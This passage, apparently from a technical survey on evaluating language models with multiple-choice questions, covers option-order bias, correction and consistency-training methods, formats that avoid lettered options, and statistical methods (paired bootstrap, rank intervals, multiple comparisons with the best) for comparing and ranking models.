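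PriDe and the reversal product narrow the placement range by similar amounts, but only the product reduces the number of reversals. In the earlier formula, accuracy at a given letter is S + F × h, where F is the flip rate and h is the accuracy on the questions whose answers change. PriDe makes h more even across the letters but hardly changes F. The product lowers F and also makes h somewhat more even.

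A more even h directly narrows the placement range but has less effect on the rank reversals, because Ok and colleagues counted those with the correct options spread over the letters. With that spread, whether two models change places depends mainly on which individual answers change, and answers still change under PriDe. PriDe stopped 3.5% of the questions from flipping but made another 2.7% start flipping. The reversal product stopped 15.9% and made only 0.9% start.

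PriDe removes the same letter preference from every question, though that preference may not fit them all. It also treats each ordering separately, so it doesn't ensure that the answers agree across orderings. The product bases each answer on two orderings, so an unusual result in one has less influence.

Some of the product's advantage may come from its extra calls. Excluding the estimation sample, PriDe makes one call per answer and the product makes two. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method makes better use of a fixed number of calls.

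Using PriDe before the product narrows the placement range more than either method alone, because PriDe removes much of the letter preference that survives the reversal. It doesn't reduce the reversals further, because it leaves the number of changing answers about the same. Applying PriDe and then batch calibration was hardly better than batch calibration alone.

The stability from the reversal product also carries over to other orderings. Ok and colleagues took four-option questions whose answers were stable across the cyclic orderings and measured how many flipped in other balanced sets of four orderings. On average, 14.6% flipped without correction, 15.8% with PriDe and 4.6% with the reversal product.

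### Stable answers that are wrong

The reversal product makes the model consistently wrong on some questions. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every cyclic ordering rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

Of the 15.9% of questions that stopped flipping with the product, about three in five became consistently right and the rest consistently wrong. Many of these questions had already been right in some orderings, so accuracy changed by less than you would expect from the number of newly stable answers. For example, a question that goes from three correct orderings out of four to all four adds only a quarter of a correct answer to the average, and one that goes from one to none subtracts a quarter.

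Nine out of ten newly stable wrong answers were the option the model had already chosen most often across the cyclic orderings and their reverses. About 38% of the newly stable wrong answers came from questions the model had got wrong in every cyclic ordering, but with different wrong options, so making those answers stable did not reduce accuracy.

The same thing can happen when a method works as intended. Suppose the model gives Saturn a content score of 2.0 and Neptune 1.8, with the same bonus for A. It is right only when Neptune is at A, so its averaged score on the question is 25%. PriDe, majority vote and mean probability all pick Saturn, and the score drops to zero. They correctly identify the option with the highest content score, but that option is the wrong answer. A lower flip rate after combining answers is therefore not evidence that more answers are correct.

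### Whether extra orderings are worth their cost

The second ordering brings most of the benefit. In the study by Khan and colleagues, combining two orderings raised accuracy by 3.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Combining all four orderings increased the gains to 5.3 and 3.8 points, so doubling the calls again added less than 2 points for each model.

They also compared running extra orderings with using the same computing resources to store the model's weights more precisely. A model with fewer bits per weight needs fewer resources to run but may be less accurate. They simulated several levels of precision and measured resource use by the amount of weight data a computer has to read. The last two columns give the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between using several orderings and using one.

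| Several orderings | One ordering | Cost of several relative to one | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit weights, two orderings | 16-bit weights | 0.78 | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| 8-bit weights, two orderings | 16-bit weights | 1.03 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| 4-bit weights, four orderings | 16-bit weights | 1.06 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| 4-bit weights, two orderings | 8-bit weights | 1.03 | −8.3 | −2.1 |

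Extra orderings were worth running as long as the weights had at least 6 bits. At 4 bits, the lower precision hurt the model more than combining answers helped, although the two losses against 16-bit weights are small enough to be chance. At 3 bits, both models were close to guessing, and four orderings barely helped because the models had little knowledge left to recover.

The 6-bit result slightly overstates the benefit of extra orderings, because even with one ordering, the 6-bit versions scored 1.8 and 0.9 points higher than the 16-bit ones. The team couldn't explain this difference. They also tested only two very small models and used a simple method of rounding the weights, so extra orderings may stop being worthwhile at a different point for other models or rounding methods. If a computer processes all the orderings of a question together, it needs to read the weights only once, and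 extra orderings take far fewer resources than the table suggests.

Combining orderings made the models' confidence more accurate too. With 16-bit weights and a single ordering, Qwen3-0.6B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 68% but was right only 49% of the time. After combining four orderings, its average probability was 58% and its accuracy was 55%.

### How much the exact set of orderings matters

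Experiments with AI judges can test whether the orderings have to be balanced. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), six open models rated stories and news summaries from 1 to 5. Each judge chose from a list describing the five scores, so rating was a kind of multiple-choice question. Some judges favored whichever score came first in the list, and others favored the last.

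Every judge rated each text ten times, and the team averaged the ratings. In one condition, every score appeared at every position equally often across the ten lists. In another, the team ordered each list at random, and in a third it used the usual order every time. It then measured how closely the average ratings correlated with human ratings.

The balanced orderings were no better than random ones in ten of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and only slightly better in the other two. But they beat the repeated order in eight combinations. The improvement was largest for strongly biased judges. The correlation rose by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B on the summaries and by 0.070 for Gemma 3 27B on the stories.

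Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering improves agreement with humans only when the judge is strongly biased. Their results are a little less clear-cut, since GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still gained a detectable 0.018 on the summaries. But removing a position preference doesn't guarantee better judgments, as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B showed no detectable gain on the stories.

Three balanced orderings gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of it, so nearly all the improvement came from changing the order rather than from averaging more ratings.

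### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer however the options are ordered, after which it needs only one call per question. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PriDe, did this in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* by adapting Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. In ordinary GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

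The permutation-aware version, PA-GRPO, groups the answers to five orderings of each question: the four cyclic ones and the reverse of the published order. Each answer earns 1 point if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. It earns another point if it matches the group's most common choice and loses one if it doesn't. If two choices tie for most common, every answer loses that point. Training then compares each answer's reward with the average over all five orderings, so a model gains little from doing well in only one ordering.

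The team trained three models on MMLU's training questions and tested them on other benchmarks in all 24 orderings. The table shows each model's average accuracy on GPQA in percent, followed by its consistency, which is the average share of orderings in which the model gives its most common choice for the question.

| Model | Untrained | PriDe | Ordinary GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 / 40.0 | 31.0 / 49.1 | 29.5 / 55.6 | 32.1 / 57.2 |
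| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 / 48.2 | 34.4 / 56.9 | 40.4 / 63.2 | 42.3 / 72.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.4 / 59.9 | 49.7 / 73.1 | 53.2 / 74.3 | 54.1 / 75.1 |

PA-GRPO gave the highest accuracy and consistency for all three models, but ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. Grouping the orderings added 9.2 points of consistency for Qwen3-8B, but only 1.6 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen3-32B. Much of the improvement seems to come from training on multiple-choice questions.

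The reward for consistency can also encourage stable wrong answers. If most of the answers in a group choose the same wrong option, each of them loses a point for being wrong and gains one for matching the majority. A correct answer in the minority gains a point for being right and loses one for differing, so both kinds of answer total zero. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, training then doesn't favor the correct answer over the popular wrong one.

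Qwen3-8B's score also depended on whether its answers were averaged over the 24 orderings or combined by majority vote. After PA-GRPO, its average accuracy on GPQA was 42.3%, but the majority vote was right on 56.7% of the questions. Before training, the vote did slightly worse than the average, at 30.4% against 32.5%. Voting helps when a model's most common answer is usually correct, and can lower the score when it isn't.

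Training with more orderings added little benefit. For Llama 3.1 8B on TinyMMLU, a small selection of MMLU questions, training with all 24 orderings instead of five raised majority-vote accuracy from 75% to 77% but took nearly five times as much computation.

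## Question formats that remove or weaken the effect of order

An evaluator can reduce or remove the influence of option order by changing what the model sees or how it answers. Averaging and correction instead keep the lettered list and deal with its effects afterwards. However, a new format may test a different ability, in which case its scores aren't comparable with older scores.

### Dashes in place of letters

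Nowak and colleagues replace the letters with identical dashes, which leaves no letter to prefer:

1. List the options with a dash before each one.
2. Ask the model to reason and then end with "the answer is" and the full text of its chosen option.
3. Extract that text with regular expressions.
4. Compare it with every option using a small embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning, and pick the most similar option.

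The last step accepts paraphrases. The procedure needs one call per question and no probabilities. With Gemma 3 12B on CommonsenseQA, it took only 3% longer than the lettered format.

The team tested 13 models on five benchmarks, with the options in the published order and with the correct option moved to each position in turn. The table's variance ratio is the variance with dashes divided by the variance with letters, as a geometric mean over the models. The last column gives the average change in accuracy in the published order, calculated from the team's results.

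| Benchmark | Variance ratio | Models whose variance rose | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 | 1 of 13 | +0.5 points |
| INCLUDE (four European languages) | 0.23 | 2 of 13 | −0.2 points |
| ARC | 0.33 | 2 of 13 | −0.7 points |
| GPQA | 0.49 | 4 of 13 | −2.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 | 6 of 13 | −2.5 points |

The threefold reduction is the average over all five benchmarks. On every benchmark except GPQA, the correct options in the worked examples moved along with the correct option in the test question. Models can copy that pattern more easily when the options have letters, which explains part of the reduction. GPQA is therefore a better guide to what an evaluator would gain. Variance there fell by about half, which makes the standard deviation about 30% smaller.

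Some of the increases are trivial. Qwen3-14B's variance on ARC almost tripled, but its standard deviation only rose from about 0.2 to 0.3 points. The standard deviation of gpt-oss-20b rose more on MMLU-Pro, from 1.9 to 3.7 points.

Dashes also leave any position preference in place, as Nowak and colleagues acknowledge. With dashes, Phi-4 scored 52.8% on MMLU-Pro in the published order but averaged 38.3% over the ten placements. A fixed position preference would largely cancel out in that average, so something else about the published order seems to help the model, though the experiment doesn't identify what.

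Using dashes keeps the task close to the original, because the model still sees all the options and picks one. But accuracy falls more for some models than for others. On GPQA in the published order, gpt-oss-20b lost 10.3 points and fell from third place to seventh. An evaluator who switches to dashes would therefore have to rerun the older models too.

### Answering before the options appear

Another approach is to have the model answer the question without seeing the options. A matcher then picks the option closest to the model's answer.

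Hanna and Feng tried two ways of matching a model's written answer to an option. In the first, they gave the same model the question, its first answer and the lettered options, and it chose the match. The second used a text comparison that selected an option identical to the answer if there was one, then one that contained the answer or was contained in it, and finally the one with the most similar embedding. If no option was similar enough, they counted the question as wrong. They also applied both methods to answers that the models had written with the options visible, to separate the effect of hiding the options from the effect of the matching method.

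The table gives accuracy and flip rate in percent on the 1,140 MMLU questions. The last row is for a different format, which shows the model one option at a time.

| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lettered list | 59.1 / 54.7 | 74.3 / 31.2 | 84.5 / 22.5 | 81.8 / 20.3 |
| Options hidden, language model matches | 59.4 / 49.4 | 68.5 / 31.8 | 83.1 / 16.5 | 81.6 / 12.6 |
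| Options hidden, text similarity | 37.4 / 0 | 40.7 / 0 | 44.7 / 0 | 46.7 / 0 |
| Options visible, language model matches | 63.1 / 53.8 | 73.3 / 31.8 | 83.0 / 20.6 | 84.2 / 16.8 |
| Options visible, text similarity | 59.0 / 51.6 | 59.2 / 29.4 | 86.2 / 16.0 | 83.4 / 16.9 |
| Each option scored alone | 55.9 / – | 67.5 / – | 85.9 / – | 82.5 / – |

With hidden options and text similarity, the flip rate must be zero, because the model answers without seeing any order and text similarity doesn't depend on an option's position. But accuracy fell by 22 to 40 points. Text matching alone doesn't explain the drop, since it did about as well as the ordinary format for three of the four models when the options were visible. A likely reason is that a model that hasn't seen the options words its answer differently from them. For GPT-4.1 mini, 14% of the answers matched no option, and only 54% of the rest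 matched the correct one.

A language model handles differences in wording better in the matching step, but it reads the options as a lettered list, so their order can affect the result again. GPT-4.1 mini became steadier with no clear loss of accuracy, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 5.8 points of accuracy and became no steadier. Llama's RStd rose from 5.6 points to 8.8, and its flip rate on ARC-Challenge rose from 30% to 36%. When the first answer fits none of the options well, their content scores in the matching step are probably close together, so even a small bias toward one letter could determine which option is chosen.

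Hiding the options also changes some questions. Suppose a question asks "Which of these planets takes the longest to go round the Sun?" and lists Mars, Saturn, Venus and Earth. Without the list, a model would probably answer Neptune, and would give the correct option, Saturn, only by luck.

The two stages are even less separate for reasoning models. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) point out in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* that such a model can reason again once it sees the options, and can then eliminate some of them instead of relying on its first answer.

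### Scoring each option alone

The last row of the table covers the method mentioned earlier, in which the model rates one option at a time, so order cannot affect the result. For each option, the model writes a short analysis and gives a score from 0 to 100. The option with the highest score is its answer. The method takes one call per option.

Ties are a practical problem. At least 99% of the scores from GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen and Llama were multiples of 5, so two options often shared the top score. Hanna and Feng broke ties with a fixed rule that ignored position. On MMLU, whether the answer was correct depended on this rule for 4.9% of the questions with Claude, 12.7% with GPT-4.1 mini, 18.8% with Qwen and 21.2% with Llama. Qwen's accuracy could have been anywhere from 59.6% to 78.3%, depending on how ties were broken.

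Claude gave finer scores and had the fewest ties, so a finer scale might help, but it wouldn't fix most of the errors. For Qwen and Llama, only about a third of the errors came from losing a tie. In the rest, a wrong option scored higher than the correct one.

Lone scoring also fails on options that refer to other options. On the 78 MMLU questions with an option such as "all of the above", accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with the ordinary list. More generally, lone scoring, like cloze scoring, removes the effect of order by preventing the model from comparing the options. In lone scoring, the model must instead rate how likely each option is to be true, and it may be able to tell which of two plausible options is better without being able to score them consistently one at a time.

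### Set-Based Prompting

Set-Based Prompting, from *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024), keeps all the options in one prompt but hides their order from the model by changing how it processes the prompt.

Current language models are mostly transformers, in which a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens. Simplified, the result for token i is

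output(i) = sum over tokens j of M(i, j) × α(i, j) × v(j)

Here v(j) is the information from token j, α(i, j) is the weight it gets, and the mask M(i, j) is 1 if token i may use token j and 0 if not. Reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change its value, so option order can affect the result only through the mask and each token's position number. The mask normally lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens, so tokens in option C can use those in A and B, but not the reverse. The position number affects the weights and, in some models, the information itself.

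Set-Based Prompting changes both:

- Every option starts at the same position number. If the question ends at position 20, each option starts at 21, and the text after the list continues from the end of the longest option.
- Tokens in one option cannot use tokens in another. The text after the list can use all of them.

Swapping two options then only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the output cannot change. The options must not be labeled with letters or numbers, because the labels would reveal an order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead put each option in quotation marks and compared the probabilities of the option texts, much as in hybrid scoring.

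The researchers compared the method with all 24 orderings of the answer options in MMLU. The Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of their results from those orderings, but the Llama 3 models scored about as low as in their worst ordering. The researchers suggest three possible drawbacks: the model does less computation, it can't use one option when processing another, and the prompts look unlike its training data. Restoring the numbers before the options raised accuracy on part of MMLU but removed the guarantee that order has no effect.

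Fine-tuning can help models handle the unfamiliar prompt format. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) reports that training models on MMLU questions in this format improved accuracy and robustness, including on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. However, the resulting score applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the one people use.

Of the formats that make order irrelevant, Set-Based Prompting changes the original task least, because the model can still compare all the options after processing them. But it requires access to the model's internals, so evaluators can't use it on closed models, and it needs separate code for each model family. The 2024 tests covered only GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, so how much it lowers current models' performance is unknown.

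### Dropping the options altogether

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues for removing the options entirely. In answer matching, the model answers the question in its own words. A second language model, which also sees no options, then decides whether that answer means the same as the correct one.

They object to options mainly because a model can sometimes find the correct one without solving the problem, not because of order. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On questions it hadn't trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. Correct options therefore differ from wrong ones in ways a model can learn to detect. This doesn't show that a model given the question relies on those differences, and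 without the fine-tuning Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

Some recent models can pick correct answers from the options alone without such training. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), GPT-5.6 answered 52% of 400 legal questions correctly when given only the options, compared with 34% for a Claude Sonnet model and 23%, about chance, for DeepSeek-R1. Because this ability varies between models, it could distort a ranking even if order had no effect.

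Chandak and colleagues also tested which method best identifies whether a model's free answer is right, using Scott's π, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems, answer matching by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, compared with 0.43 for judging each option separately, 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.07 for cloze scoring. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent models used for matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

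This comparison uses the free answer as the standard, so if a model recognizes the correct option but couldn't have produced it, that counts as an error of the multiple-choice test. This standard is reasonable for a chatbot, since users rarely supply options, but less so for a decision model, which must choose from a fixed set.

The strongest practical objection to removing the answer options is that many questions then have no unique answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, and the remainder leaned toward science and mathematics. Raman and colleagues used simple text filters and kept 7,130 of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, but some of those still couldn't be graded automatically as free text.

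Grading introduces errors, as extracting a letter does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a language model's grades matched carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 answers, against 83.8% for a rule-based grader. Language-model judges did worse in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), rejecting 16% to 20% of the correct answers in a different set of 384. If a grader rejected 16% of correct answers and made no other errors, a model that is right 70% of the time would score 59%. If the grader rejected one model's style of answer more often than another's, it could also reverse their ranking. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers.

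Cost is a weaker objection to answer matching. In one set of tests, the method cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

### Comparing scores with and without options

Guessing alone makes scores with options higher. If a model can produce the answer to a share P of the questions and guesses among K options on the rest, it should score P + (1 − P)/K. Raman and colleagues treat anything above that as a sign that the model is exploiting the options:

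exploitation = accuracy with options − [P + (1 − P)/K]

A model with 60% accuracy on free answers should get 70% with four options. If it gets 80%, the exploitation is 10 points.

One study tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of free-answer performance when models could reason only before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing them scored significantly higher on multiple choice than on free answers. Because this advantage depends on the model and on when it reasons, no single formula can convert multiple-choice scores into free-answer scores.

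Answer options can also lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from HiToM, a test of reasoning about what other people believe. Reasoning models improved substantially, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When options were listed, the reasoning models had often looked for ways to justify them instead of working through the story.

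Rankings sometimes stay the same when the answer options are removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the same news questions with and without options. Accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower without them, and the weakest models dropped most, but the ranking was the same whichever of three language models did the grading. But Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed places on the filtered MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions. Chat models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rise, while some open models fell.

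A model can get nearly the same total score with and without answer options while earning credit on different questions. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without them on the same 200 questions about space and movement in video. Half credit for partly correct answers raised the score without options to 55.0%. But of the questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong with options, it answered 37% at least partly correctly without them.

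## How to compare and rank models over several orderings

An evaluator who keeps the usual lettered options can test two models on several orderings of those options and compare their average scores. The result then depends less on how the dataset arranged the options, but it still depends on which questions the benchmark contains, and a fair comparison has to account for both.

### Comparing two models

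The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose several orderings for each question, such as the four rotations of a random ordering, and give both models the same ones.
2. Record whether each model is right in each ordering.
3. For each question, subtract the share of orderings that model Y gets right from the share that model X gets right.
4. Average these differences over all the questions. The result is X's lead.
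5. Draw as many questions as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all. Average their differences, and repeat the draw 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results give a confidence interval for the lead.

The fifth step is a bootstrap. It estimates how much the lead would vary if the benchmark had different questions of the same kind. Here are four invented questions:

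| Question | X right | Y right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +0.50 |

If these were the whole benchmark, X's lead would be 0.75/4, or about 19 points. The bootstrap draws whole rows, never a single ordering from a row.

Both models need to answer the same questions because some questions are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error. Suppose X and Y each score about 75% on 1,000 questions in one ordering, so each score has a standard error of 1.37 points. The standard error of their difference is 1.94 points if an evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, but only 1.22 points if the evaluator pairs the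 results by question and those results have a correlation of 0.6.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average. Dividing the standard deviation of the per-question differences by √N gives nearly the same standard error. The bootstrap is more useful for ranks, which have no such simple formula. If several questions share a passage of text, the evaluator should treat each passage and its questions as one unit.

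### Why more orderings cannot replace more questions

For each question in each ordering, the difference between the models is +1 if only model X is right, −1 if only model Y is right and 0 otherwise. This difference varies partly because the models do well on different questions and partly because their answers can change with the ordering. Let B be the variance between questions of the average difference over all orderings. Let W be the variance between orderings of the same question, averaged over all questions.

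If the evaluator draws M random orderings for each question and averages over them, the variance within a question falls to W/M. B stays the same, because a reordered question is still the same question. One question's average therefore has a variance of B + W/M, and averaging over N independent questions divides that by N:

standard error of the lead = √((B + W/M) / N)

Miller derives the same formula for repeated answers to one prompt. If B is 0.10 and W is 0.05, their sum is 0.15, so in any one ordering, exactly one of the two models is right on about 15% of the questions.

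| Questions | Orderings of each | Calls per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.22 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.12 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.06 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.02 points |
| 1,000 | No limit | | 1.00 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.61 points |

Making four times as many calls lowers the error from 1.22 points to 1.06 if the extra calls repeat the same questions in new orderings, but to 0.61 if they use new questions.

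Extra orderings help more when answers are less stable. With B at 0.05 and W at 0.10, the error for one ordering is again 1.22 points, but four orderings lower it to 0.87 and the limit is 0.71. This may be the more common case for models that sample their answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that random variation in their answers typically adds more error to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between typical models was 11 points with unpaired single answers. Either pairing the results or averaging repeated answers lowered it to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4. Averaging over orderings also reduces this randomness, because each ordering requires a new answer.

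Detecting a small lead takes a large benchmark, even with many orderings. With B at 0.10 and W at 0.05, detecting a true lead of 1 point four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 11,800 questions with one ordering, 8,800 with four, and 7,800 with unlimited orderings. In a noisier example from Miller with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable lead from about 13 points to about 7.5.

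Small leads on real leaderboards often fail such tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In seven pairs, the two models scored within 2 points of each other. Six of those differences were not significant under any of four statistical tests, and the tests gave conflicting results for the seventh.

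An evaluator who runs 1,000 questions in four orderings has 4,000 results per model but only 1,000 independent questions. Treating all 4,000 results as independent would give an error of 0.61 points in the example above, instead of 1.06. With more orderings, the mistaken figure would keep shrinking toward zero while the real error stayed at 1.00 or above. Miller found the same problem with MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the translations as independent gave an error of 0.86 points instead of 1.62.

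*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than their paraphrases for this reason. It also cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

A bootstrap can also overstate the error. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of resampling when each question has several runs. Two of them gave intervals that were too wide, and another estimated a different quantity. For example, drawing a question and then only one of its four orderings gives the error of a single-ordering score, which is 1.22 points here, even though the evaluator averaged over four.

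The order SD is not a confidence interval either. With W at 0.05, the lead on 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across random orderings. Suppose the lead averages 1.5 points over four orderings. Its full standard error is 1.06 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6 and Y could still be the better model. Using only the order SD would give a standard error of 0.7/√4 = 0.35 points and make the lead look secure.

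In an extreme case that Wang describes, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. Rerunning them would show no variation, yet a two-question gap could easily be due to chance. Measuring variation between runs is enough only when those exact questions are all that matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

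### Separating order from random answers

W includes random variation in the answers as well as the effect of order. Both make the lead uncertain, so both belong in its error, but anyone claiming that a model is sensitive to option order needs to separate the two.

The control is to repeat one ordering as many times as there are different orderings, as Song and colleagues did for Jev and other models. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, used it in a June 2026 audit of 18 models that accept images. They ran each question in six random orderings. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, they also ran some datasets six times in a single ordering, then calculated

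excess from order = flip rate over six orderings − flip rate over six repeats

At temperature 0, the excess on MMLU-Pro was about 51% to 75% of the flip rate over six orderings, so between a quarter and a half of the flip rate could have come from random variation.

In the audit, flip rates across three multiple-choice datasets were 9% for GPT-5.5, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 79% for Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, the smallest model. The temperature-0 control covered only the two Gemini models, so the figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude include an unknown amount of random variation.

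The subtraction gives only a rough estimate. A question that flips in both tests cancels out, even if order also affects it, so the excess can be too small. The excess can also be negative by chance. Paruchuri and colleagues found that order's share of the flips was no longer a stable measure at temperatures of 0.7 and above.

Variances are easier to separate because they add, so an evaluator can subtract the noise from W as they would from the order SD.

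### New settings for every question

The error formula assumes that the evaluator draws orderings separately for each question. If all the questions share a setting, their results can rise or fall together, as they do when every correct option is at one letter. Let v be the average variance of one question's result across settings, and c the average covariance between two questions. A run's accuracy then varies with

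variance = v/N + c × (N − 1)/N

The first part shrinks as the benchmark grows, but the second hardly changes. With v at 0.05, c at 0.0004 and 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 2.1 points, and with a million questions it would still be 2.0 points. If each question gets its own random setting, c is close to zero and the standard deviation for 1,000 questions falls to 0.7 points.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to worked examples, task descriptions, prompt formats and option labels in *Instance-level Randomization*. In one test with shared settings, Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth among seven models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the best ending for a text. Reducing the standard deviation of the average score to 2 points took about 6.5 runs with the usual method and about 3 with new settings for every question.

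Some of that saving came from varying several factors between runs, which already reduced the standard deviation faster than the usual method of varying only one. They didn't vary the order of the options, but their argument applies to order as well.

Two models should still get the same setting on each question. An evaluator can arrange this by using the same random seed to draw the settings for every model.

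### Finding the best of many models

Separate error bars on each model's score don't show which model is best. Two models' intervals can overlap even when the paired difference between them clearly favors one. Error bars can also make the top model look better than it is, because its score is likely to be partly due to luck.

If 20 models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the top score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. On about 40% of such leaderboards, the leader's 95% confidence interval will lie entirely above its true accuracy.

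Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. Two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, which the team estimates is 0.9 points too high. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To test the correction, the team repeatedly ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

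*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that an ordinary interval is enough to compare one named pair of models. But calling a model the best of a group requires stating which models are in the group and controlling the chance of error across all the comparisons.

Multiple Comparisons with the Best does this by returning a set of possible winners instead of one. It can work as follows:

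1. Take one model as a candidate for best, and calculate each rival's lead over it from the paired differences, with a standard error.
2. Bootstrap whole questions, using the same draw for every model. In each draw, find how far each rival's lead rises above its observed value, in standard errors, and record the largest rise.
3. Use the 95th percentile of these rises as the candidate's threshold.
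4. Drop the candidate if any rival's observed lead is larger than the threshold.
5. Repeat for every model. Those that remain are the possible winners.

The best model can be left out of the set only by chance, since no other model is truly better, and the threshold limits the probability of this to about 5%. The set will be large if the benchmark is small or the models perform similarly.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) applied a version of this method to data modeled on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. When the prompts were resampled, the reported leader was truly the best model 0% to 58% of the time. On six tasks, sets that contained the best model at least 95% of the time included 8 to 35 models.

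Requiring the top-ranked model to be truly the best is a strict standard when many models are nearly tied. A leader that is actually second by a tenth of a point counts as a failure, although a user who chose it would get almost the same performance. The prompts also seem to be the test items themselves. If so, the result measures question-sampling error rather than the effect of wording or option order.

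*What Comes Next?* (2026) scored 32 systems that continue stories in text, images and speech. It resampled its 900 story transitions 20,000 times, using the same draws for every system. The leader scored 7.75 and the runner-up 7.73. The leader was ahead in 89% of the draws, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero, so their order is uncertain.

Before looking at the ranks, the researchers grouped the 12 systems built on three large language models. Each of these 12 beat all of the other 20, even after a correction for multiple comparisons across all 496 possible pairs.

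### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the positions a model could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one by testing every pair of models. If rank 1 is the best, then

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models that are significantly better
- worst possible rank = the number of models − the number that are significantly worse

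If 2 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, its rank interval runs from 3 to 6. The method uses Holm's correction, which makes each test stricter to account for the number of tests.

They applied it to 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The average scores were the same in every analysis, but the intervals depended on what the researchers treated as an independent unit:

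| Unit | Number of units | What the intervals allow for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 570,000 | Only this set of questions and wordings | Models clearly separated |
| Prompt wording | 100 | New wordings of the same questions | Much the same |
| Subject | 57 | New subjects and questions | Intervals overlap; three models could be fourth |

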